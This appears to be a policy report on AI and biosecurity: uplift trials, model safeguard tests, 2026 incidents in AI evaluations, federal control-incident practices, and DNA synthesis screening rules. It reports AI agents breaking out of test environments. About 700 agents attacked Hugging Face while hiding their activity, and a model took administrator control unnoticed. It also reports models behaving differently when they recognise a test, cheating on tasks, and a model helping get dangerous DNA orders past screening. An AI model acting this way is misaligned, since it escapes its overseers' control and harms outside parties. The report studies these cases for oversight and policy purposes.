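The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them produced the right DNA, which implied a success rate of 21% at the hands-on step. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded at the hands-on step. The success rate at that step could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29).

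Some of these failures occurred because the chatbots often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

That is plausible, but people who chose the right DNA may also have been better at laboratory work, so correcting everyone else's choice might not have produced the same 41% success rate. Better written answers from the 2026 models also don't show that novices would succeed in the laboratory. SecureBio had already taken a position, too. Nine days earlier, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) had argued that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence. Still, the notebooks make it much harder to use the trial as proof that poor laboratory skills will keep novices from succeeding,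 however good the models become.

### What testers concluded about the 2026 models

The trial used models from mid-2025. Evidence about newer models comes mainly from benchmarks and system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a model.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer biology questions. Only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, virology and knowledge of biological risks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model passed OpenAI's thresholds for "high" capability on three of four evaluations after adjustment for refusals. OpenAI therefore rated the model's biological and chemical risk as high, one level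 below critical. It rated the cyber risk as critical, as it had for GPT-6 Astra. It cautioned that the tests measure particular abilities and don't fully examine whether the model could help cause biological harm.

SecureBio reached a fairly similar view of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The model scored far above human experts on the question benchmarks, but SecureBio found mixed results compared with earlier models and no sudden jump in biological ability. The model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and lower on two of SecureBio's other benchmarks.

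These scores show that the models' knowledge has increased since mid-2025, but cannot be converted into a figure for uplift. To estimate how much GPT-6 Astra would help a beginner in a laboratory, a regulator would have to extrapolate from older models or pay for another trial.

### Testing the safeguards

A model's abilities matter less if ordinary users can't reach them, so testers compare versions of the same model with different protections. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards, with the outside filters switched off, and in a "railfree" version that had neither the filters nor the training to refuse. The railfree version shows what the model can do, and the other versions show how much of that each layer of protection blocks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a similar comparison for an earlier model.

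One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help get dangerous DNA orders past a supplier's screening. Without their external filters, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem, because versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout. The weakness mattered because someone might bypass the filters with a jailbreak, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer.

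SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A government tester given 30 days could have done the same work, but one given two days might have missed the fault, and OpenAI would have had little time to fix it.

A refusal rate can also overstate how well a model's safeguards work. In a similar SecureBio test, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of the requests but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. Even a 100% refusal rate covers only the requests tested, and an attacker can keep rephrasing. As of April, SecureBio had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around GPT-5.5's safeguards.

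### What three successes in ten runs can show

Cyber testers often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. In UK AISI's simulation, a model completed the whole network attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later result was 6 of 10.

The obvious estimate from the first result is a success rate of 30%. To see how uncertain that is, one can ask which true rates would make 3 successes in 10 a reasonably likely result:

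- If the true rate were 6.7%, 3 or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time.
- If the true rate were 65.2%, 3 or fewer successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%, if the runs are independent and the model has the same chance of success in each.

For 6 of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%, so the two ranges overlap substantially. If the model's true success rate had been 45% both times, a gap of three or more successes would still appear in about 26% of such comparisons. A regulator could not conclude from these 20 runs alone that the ability had grown, let alone doubled.

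The regulator could say that the model can carry out the attack, because it did so three times. It could also reject a developer's claim that the attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, since a model with a 5% success rate would succeed 3 or more times in 10 runs only about 1% of the time. A law banning models with a success rate above 50% would be much harder to enforce with this test, because the interval extends well to either side of that limit. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would shrink to about 21% to 40%, and the regulator could say with some confidence that the model's success rate was below 50%.

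Real attackers can try again. At a success rate of 6.7%, the bottom of the range for the first result, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, which could make later attempts harder.

### Why a score can mislead

Repeating a test reduces chance error but can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. This can happen when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 tasks in a simulation based on the company's internal coding work. OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

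Suppose the older model never recognises a test, while the newer one recognises half of them and behaves perfectly in those. The newer model would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often in real work. A simulation based on real tasks should be harder to recognise, but a lower count could still mean that the model behaves better, recognises more tests, or both.

Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheats. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this choice. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the tester excludes the runs with cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it didn't do, but counting it as failure may understate what the model could do without cheating.

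Even permitted help, such as web search, can affect a comparison between models. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on one SecureBio biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had used web search and the models it was compared with had not. The correction was small, but it would have changed the model's classification under a rule with a 60% threshold.

Testers can also fail to bring out a model's full ability, which is called weak elicitation. Comparing the two versions of GPT-6 Astra gives an unusually good measure of this because they have identical weights. On a test of knowledge about biological risks, the ordinary version answered 63.3% of the questions correctly and refused 29.2%. The other version, GPT-Rosalind-6, answered 78.3% correctly and refused 9.4%, so the training to refuse had concealed knowledge the model already had.

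OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal by GPT-Rosalind-6 as a correct answer, which gave 85%. The company's indicative threshold for high capability on this test is 80%, so the model exceeds it only when refusals count as correct. This method probably overstates the model's knowledge, but it is the safer choice for a regulator because someone who removes the safeguards could get the answers the model refused to give.

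### When tests reached real companies

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards and encourage it to keep trying so that they can measure its full ability. The test environment then has to contain whatever the model does, and in 2026 several environments failed to do so.

About 700 of the agents in OpenAI's cyber evaluation took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, communicating with each other and trying to hide what they were doing, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. GPT-6 Astra was not among them, but in a separate internal test, an experimental version of it gained administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not notice immediately.

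Before the models entered three real organisations' systems, Anthropic had told them that they were in an offline simulation. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test may attack a real company as if the company were part of the exercise, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half affected an outside party. The piece puts the real number at more than 80, but that is the co-founder's own tally, and Mitiga sells security services. Some victims learned of the incidents late. OpenAI, for example, notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government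 system.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and said that those in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This is the company's own account, but it fits the way the test worked, since the agents were most dangerous during the evaluation, before the public could use them.

The companies responded by restricting some tests. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It said it would still work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations. Stopping a badly contained test is sensible, but a long halt to external testing would leave regulators and customers relying more on developers' own results.

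### The federal practices of 16 October 2026

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents, mainly meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST that began as the AI Safety Institute, developed them with the NSA and CISA. The practices draw partly on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

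The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or means of oversight. An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system, though it may also target another company's computers. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists examples that don't involve hacking, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment or contacting an outsider without permission.

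The practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting:

1. Before a test, the organisation gives the agent only the access it needs, limits its connections to an approved list and checks that staff can stop it quickly. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before the test begins.
2. During the test, staff monitor the agent for attempts to leave its permitted area. They can plant decoys outside that area, so that any agent that touches one reveals that it has left.
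3. If something goes wrong, staff shut the agent down and preserve the model and the test environment for investigators.
4. Before restarting, they confirm that the monitoring, network limits and shutdown controls work.
5. Afterwards, the organisation meets any legal duty to report. The agencies also ask it to share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and with the public where appropriate.

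The agencies want organisations to red-team these controls, using both people and AI systems, before relying on them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they recommend red-teaming with AI systems only where an agent that exceeded its task could not harm critical systems. They also recommend independent auditors and evaluators. An approved list of connections would have addressed the mistake in Anthropic's tests fairly directly, because it would have blocked the open internet even if the testing partner misunderstood the set-up.

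The definition of a control incident leaves out cases where an agent obeys a malicious instruction that an outsider hid in a web page, because the agencies treat the action as instructed. That keeps the category focused on agents that depart from their task on their own. But during an incident, staff may not know whether an outsider gave the instruction, and they have to stop the agent either way.

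TechRadar's article argues that the practices do little for victims. Hugging Face was not training or evaluating the agents that attacked it, so a guide for testers would not have helped it detect them. The agencies could reply that preventing an escape protects every potential victim, but a company whose systems an agent has entered needs to hear about it quickly. The practices ask for reports to CAISSI and the NSA but create no new duty to warn the victim.

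According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering two parts for its revised incident-response guide, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It also plans to examine what evidence organisations should keep and share after an incident.

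## Rules on screening DNA orders

Someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still has to obtain the DNA, and laboratories have long ordered theirs online from suppliers. No federal statute makes an American supplier check what its customers ask it to make, so the government has worked through research grants instead. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued its strictest version of that approach so far, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. (DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids, and a nucleotide is one letter of either.)

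### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a piece of the smallpox genome, for delivery to a house in London. The piece contained 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters, and scientists had helped him look for one that posed as little hazard as possible. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American policy as a series of reactions to episodes like this. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed tying federal research money to the use of suppliers that met them. The government did not adopt the funding condition until 2024.

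In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus containing more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the related virus used in the vaccine. DNA suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to this crime. When federal officials took up screening in 2007, they preferred voluntary guidelines, which they could revise as the science changed.

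The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in 2010. Its successor, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), addressed buyers as well as suppliers. It also recommended expanding screening beyond sequences from regulated organisms to cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

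Many suppliers followed the advice, but it put them at a disadvantage. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that the market favours companies that cut costs by not screening. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, adds that suppliers that screen sometimes have to turn away orders, which may then go to competitors that don't.

The 2024 framework was meant to correct this by sending federally funded customers to suppliers that screened orders. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) lists six requirements for suppliers. They had to screen orders, check the customer behind any order containing a sequence of concern, report orders that looked illegitimate, keep records and protect their computer systems. They also had to attest that they were following the framework, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency.

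An attestation could be just a few sentences long, like Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*. The company states that it understands the requirement, "self-attests" to complying and will update the statement if anything changes. A buyer can't tell from the attestation which software the company uses or how many dangerous sequences the software misses.

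### What applied on 13 October 2026

The framework had two stages, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* sets out. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. From 13 October 2026, they were to do three further things:

- screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides;
- look for sequences known to cause harm even if they come from an unlisted organism;
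- look for sets of short sequences that a customer could join into a dangerous longer one.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the office missed the deadline by 15 months. As a result, the old framework had been neither confirmed nor replaced by October 2026.

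Commentators disagree about whether the framework still bound anyone. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) treats 13 October as a deadline still in force and complains that the government had not issued its promised guidance. Epstein and colleagues write that Trump's order "countermanded" the requirements, and ChinaTalk writes that the administration "nixed" the framework. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* says more cautiously that the missed deadline left the current standards unclear.

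The official notice gives some support to the cautious view. ASPR announced that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework and promised to update the page once a new one was available, which suggests the old one stayed in place until then. But ASPR didn't tell agencies in the notice to enforce the framework in the meantime, and Trump had already revoked the Biden order that created it. Hopkins notes that the revocation called the framework's standing into question.

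The duty applied to researchers through their grants, so whether a laboratory had reason to follow the framework on 13 October probably depended on whether its award terms included it, regardless of what the White House was planning. Suppliers had to decide whether to pay for more demanding screening that the government might be about to drop. The uncertainty lasted another 23 days, until NSTM-6 replaced the framework.

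### What NSTM-6 requires

The rule that federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers also binds those who receive the money through another recipient. To be certified as an "Adherent Supplier", according to NTI, a company must:

1. run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener, a screening system that NIST has verified;
2. verify its customers;
3. report flagged orders that it can't resolve;
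4. keep records for at least eight years.

The Guardian's 78-nucleotide piece of smallpox DNA would have been too short for the first stage of the 2024 framework, but it is long enough for NSTM-6, which has a 50-nucleotide limit.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and the algorithm that define sequences of concern, and red-team both screeners and suppliers. This is the largest change from 2024, when a supplier could qualify by simply stating that it complied. A single official list should also reduce disputes between suppliers about which orders need a closer look, although a mistake in it would affect everyone who uses it.

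The 2024 framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders, but a supplier might hesitate to report a customer it wanted to keep. Under NSTM-6, the verified screener will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST will standardize the deadlines and procedures for reporting.

The policy connects compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Violators can lose funding immediately, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

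The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Science*. Counted from 5 November 2026, that period ends around 11 October 2027, when the last requirements should take effect.

### An ordinary university order

Suppose that in November 2027 a doctoral student with a federal grant needs a gene 900 nucleotides long to study why some bacteria glow.

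The purchasing office at the student's university checks that the supplier is certified. The supplier confirms who she is and where she works, then runs the sequence through its verified screener. The gene is unrelated to any pathogen or toxin, so the screener finds nothing, and the supplier makes and ships the DNA. The supplier keeps the record until at least November 2035. If the system works well, the student notices no difference from ordering in 2023.

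If a screener flags a vaccine researcher's order for a gene from a dangerous virus, it reports the order to the authorities. The supplier asks the researcher about the project, the laboratory and the intended use. It can fill the order if the answers satisfy it, and otherwise it sends its own report. A legitimate researcher can therefore appear in an FBI file. How much this matters will depend on the number of false alarms and on the procedures NIST writes, since investigators who receive thousands of harmless reports may pay less attention to a real threat.

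The student also needs primers, short pieces of DNA that researchers use to copy a longer stretch. Hers are 20 nucleotides long, below the limit, so the supplier doesn't have to screen them. According to NTI, she must still buy them from a certified supplier.

A student who uses her grant to buy a gene from a cheaper, uncertified supplier breaks the policy even if the sequence is harmless, and her university could lose funding. Universities will probably respond by blocking uncertified suppliers in their purchasing software, which is simpler than relying on every student to remember the rule.

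A start-up across the street, with only private investors, can order either gene from the uncertified supplier without breaking the policy.

### Synthesizers in the laboratory

Rules for benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make DNA without a supplier, have become stricter in three steps:

- The 2023 guidance recommended that manufacturers build in a check for sequences of concern and verify who was buying, according to ASPR.
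- The 2024 framework made federally funded laboratories buy their machines from manufacturers that followed its terms.
- NSTM-6 requires the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. NTI adds that it permits limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

Controlling each job a DNA synthesizer runs is much better than controlling its sale, because a check at the time of purchase doesn't cover the people who later use the machine. A respectable university may keep one for ten years and give hundreds of people access to it.

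But the new requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science that the many synthesizers already in use could still be misused, as 王 reports. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, and owners have little reason to give up a working machine for one that needs permission to run. A privately funded laboratory can avoid the requirement altogether.

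Monrad and colleagues at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio consider secure synthesizers necessary for their 2030 goals. As far as they can tell, nobody in the field works full-time on securing them.

### Praise and criticism

Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed NSTM-6. Drew Endy of Stanford told Science that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse. Monrad and colleagues called it a "big step" but acknowledged that it doesn't settle every problem.

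Nearly everyone objects that it covers only buyers with federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of the research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Trump's 2025 order had aimed to extend screening to that research. NSTM-6 says that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone because one system is easier to run than two, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start screening.

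The 25% figure also understates the problem in one respect, because a lone attacker probably has no federal grant. The policy can still stop an insider, or an outsider who poses as one. Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies to screen all their customers, which would hinder a skilled person acting alone.

He also criticized the 50-nucleotide limit, because someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Monrad and colleagues report that new methods of assembling genomes from short pieces have made this a more serious concern in the past six months. They think that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, and that AI agents may be able to get around many current screening protocols unless developers patch them. A lower limit would catch more, but it would also produce more false alarms, because short sequences turn up in many harmless organisms.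 Orders split between suppliers are even harder to detect, because each company sees only its own part. Sending reports and records to one federal office could help investigators connect the parts, though perhaps only after the DNA has arrived.

The timetable depends heavily on NIST, whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted that the money was certain and noted how much NIST has to do in a short time. If NIST verifies only a few screeners by October 2027, suppliers will have to compete for them or lose their federally funded customers. Before the policy came out, Hopkins warned that requiring outside screening services too early could constrict the market, and that a mandate without tested measurement methods could become a paperwork exercise. Universities will also need to find staff time, and Esvelt expects much more work for their biosafety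 officers.

Gronvall objects more broadly that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, and screening does nothing about those. She supports screening but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic. Screening and preparedness don't really compete for funding, because suppliers and their customers pay for most screening, whereas vaccines for a future pandemic need public money.

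The rules may change again. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is sensible when the technology is changing. But suppliers have already spent two years preparing for requirements that the government then rewrote.

### The bills in Congress

Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills on DNA screening before them. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in the Senate on 29 January 2026. Hopkins describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* sets out its four parts:

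- The Commerce Department would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers.
- NIST would run a "sandbox", a place to test biosecurity tools and try out more flexible rules.
- The government would assess all its existing powers over biosecurity and plan how to close the gaps.
- Agencies would begin carrying out that plan, as far as current law allows.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026. According to *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, its stated purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. ChinaTalk names Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan as sponsors of a House screening bill, evidently this one, and calls it narrower than the Senate's.

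A narrow bill may be easier to pass. Members who agree about DNA screening may disagree about reorganizing every federal biosecurity power, and a bill that does both gives more committees a reason to claim jurisdiction. Hopkins lists disputes over jurisdiction among the reasons bipartisan bills have stalled before. But the sandbox and the review in S. 3741 would help the government adapt when someone finds a way around the current rules.

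NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Its version would require screening by every supplier, reseller and synthesizer manufacturer, including for sales to foreign customers. Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test the screeners, including against sequences designed by AI. This would largely extend the NSTM-6 system to buyers it leaves out, so the work NIST is starting now would still be useful.

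The proposal has unusual support from the companies it would regulate. Gammack writes that synthetic DNA suppliers are asking for enforceable rules, and the major American ones have endorsed legislation for the whole market. Their motives are partly commercial, since a universal rule would remove the price advantage of competitors that don't screen. Hopkins warns that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect them from smaller rivals. A market in verified screening services would reduce that danger, because small suppliers could pay for a service instead of building their own.

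AI developers want a law too. On 3 June 2026, an open letter called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. *Open Letter* (2026), an article on the biotechnology news site GEN, describes the signatories as life-sciences researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. According to ChinaTalk, they included the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis).

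The letter was easy for those three to sign because, as ChinaTalk observes, the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and costs AI developers very little. A law would also give AI companies added protection when their own safeguards fail. The letter's argument may still be right, and the DNA suppliers' support for legislation makes it harder to dismiss as one industry shifting its costs onto another. But the letter is weak evidence that the same executives would accept equally firm rules for their models.

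### Rules outside Washington

Other governments have chosen quite different approaches. Most of the entries below come from Hopkins' survey, which describes the position in about March 2026.

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers and buyers, by choice | Published; voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells nucleic acids in the EU | Under consideration; adoption expected in 2027 |
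| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled |
| China | No national rule or guidance on screening | Nobody; some large suppliers screen by choice | No measure |
| California | AB 1864 | Suppliers in the state | Introduced 11 February 2026 |
| Sources | Hopkins; Gammack | | |

The EU's proposal would go furthest. It would apply regardless of who pays for the research, so it would cover the private buyers that NSTM-6 misses. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue, compared with 3% for AI developers under the AI Act. But because enforcement would be left to 27 national governments, a supplier could set up in whichever country audits least.

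Britain's approach resembles American policy in 2023. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), aims to reduce deliberate and accidental misuse while supporting legitimate work. It covers screening of both sequences and customers, with closer checks for higher risks. Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition, so a British laboratory that ignores the guidance breaks no rule.

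New Zealand's bill would make screening compulsory and leave the details to regulators. It stalled because it also contains contested provisions on genetically modified organisms. An American screening rule could also fail if its sponsors put it in a bill with controversial provisions, even if few people oppose the rule itself.

China has more DNA suppliers than any other country without national screening guidance. ChinaTalk puts its share of the world total at about 34%. Some of the largest, including BGI and Tsingke, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attest that they screen. Chinese suppliers are in much the same position as American suppliers before 2024, when responsible companies followed a common protocol but nobody could make the others join.

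California has a 2022 statute on gene synthesis suppliers and its public universities. AB 1864 would go further, with requirements similar to those in S. 3741. New York's legislature has had a bill since January 2025. Gammack credits California for acting but thinks a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to evade.

### How a gap in one country affects the others

Suppliers ship DNA across borders, so a buyer refused by one company can try another abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, of which only a small fraction have a screening process that outsiders can identify. Many of the rest operate in low- and middle-income countries, where governments usually haven't considered screening.

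Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If there were 700 suppliers and exactly 80% did this, 140 would still not do both. A buyer who knew which ones they were would need to order from only one of them, and screening by the other 560 would not prevent the sale.

A buyer who doesn't know which suppliers screen and picks one at random has an 80% chance of reaching one that does. If those companies always recognized and reported dangerous orders, the authorities would learn of four out of five such buyers after their first attempt. If refusals went unreported, a buyer who tried five suppliers at random would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one that didn't screen. Reporting therefore matters as much as refusal, and reports have to be shared across borders to be fully effective. Hopkins notes that mistrust between the United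 States and China makes this sharing harder.

This is why Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers would let an order through. Certification makes that harder. A university has to know which suppliers qualify, so NSTM-6 needs some kind of list, and anyone who can read it can see which suppliers are missing. Some uncertainty remains because an uncertified supplier may still screen carefully, but the problem gets worse as certification becomes normal and the uncertified companies stand out.

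### What access to the American market can do

The more foreign suppliers want American customers, the further American conditions can spread screening abroad. Hopkins estimates that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. If foreign suppliers met the American standard and used the same system for all their customers, the standard would spread without a treaty. Hopkins thinks this could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

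That estimate assumes a rule that covers the whole American market, and NSTM-6 doesn't. Most purchases come from drug companies, universities and contract research or manufacturing firms, and many of the companies don't depend on federal grants. To avoid complying, a foreign supplier could give up its federally funded customers and keep the rest. Under a law like S. 3741, it would have to give up all its American customers, which very few large suppliers could afford.

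Even a universal American rule would have two limits. A supplier could screen only its American orders, unless certification required screening all orders. And a company that has never sold to Americans would lose nothing by ignoring the rule. ChinaTalk therefore argues that the US should raise screening in its AI talks with China, since the subject is narrow and fairly easy to verify, and neither government has a strong reason to refuse. An EU law would also help, because a supplier facing the same requirement in both markets would find it hard to give up either one.

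## How screening software works and how well it detects redesigned sequences

Every rule on DNA screening depends on software that can recognise a dangerous sequence. Most of this software looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that screening software often missed them. The developers updated the software, and later tests suggest that it can detect sequences redesigned with the tools in wide use today, though it may miss those made with better tools.

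### From order to shipment

A customer sends the supplier a file containing the letters of the sequence, along with a name and address. In outline, the supplier then does the following:

1. The software divides the sequence into overlapping windows. Under the method that HHS recommended in 2010, each window was 200 letters long, so a gene of 900 letters gave 701 windows.
2. It compares each window with a database of known sequences. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a 2026 review, it compares both the DNA and the protein that the DNA would produce, because different DNA letters can encode the same protein.
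3. It finds the closest relative of each window, called the best match. If this comes from a regulated organism or toxin, the software flags the order.
4. A member of staff reviews the flagged order.
5. The supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence, then ships the DNA or refuses the order.

The best-match rule exists because related organisms share many genes. If a harmless bacterium has exactly the same gene as a regulated one, the gene probably isn't what makes the regulated one dangerous, so the software lets it through. This is only a rule of thumb, and Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) caution in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* that a sequence can match an unregulated organism and still be harmful.

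EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) recommends that suppliers confirm the customer's identity for every order, but they need to confirm legitimacy only when an order contains a sequence of concern. Some suppliers receive so many orders that they can only check identity automatically. Checking legitimacy takes judgement because the evidence customers send varies a lot in quality and detail.

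Government rules leave most of the technical choices to suppliers. As *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* points out, the resulting systems differ widely, so two suppliers can follow the same rule and flag different orders.

### Why the rules are moving from resemblance to function

Screening by resemblance to listed species can miss a dangerous sequence that has been redesigned to look different but work the same way. It may also flag harmless sequences, because most genes in even very dangerous bacteria have little or nothing to do with the danger.

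The second stage of the 2024 American framework was meant to catch more of what such screening misses. Ram describes this change as a shift from resemblance to function. A protein's function is what it does in a living thing, such as blocking a process a cell needs to survive.

Function is harder to define than resemblance because a protein's effect can depend on the host and on other proteins. Experts also have to agree which functions are harmful enough to flag. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) explains that function is also harder to test, because most laboratory data come from natural proteins or close variants, and laboratories struggle to standardise their measurements. Making a dangerous protein to check whether the software was right would itself create a risk.

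One proposal is to start with a model that would try to rule out one specified harmful function, rather than predict everything a protein does. If the model rated the function as likely or gave an inconclusive result, a person would review the order. Toxins would come first because scientists understand them comparatively well.

A supplier would need many such models, and their false alarms would add up. In a hypothetical case where 50 models each wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless sequences, and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 4.9% of harmless sequences. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest combining several models' predictions into a single profile.

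### The 2025 study of redesigned proteins

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested four screening tools in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). The team included people from the companies and organisations that build the tools. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers used open-source AI software to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. They then checked whether the tools flagged the corresponding DNA.

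The screening tools could not reliably detect redesigned sequences and missed thousands of variants. The developers then wrote and deployed updates. Wittmann and colleagues report that these updates greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original protein, but they do not claim that the tools now catch everything.

The focus on variants likely to work is reasonable, since a variant that is no longer toxic poses little threat. But the researchers used computer predictions to estimate which variants would work and did not make any of the proteins in a laboratory, so they could not establish how many of the variants that escaped detection were dangerous.

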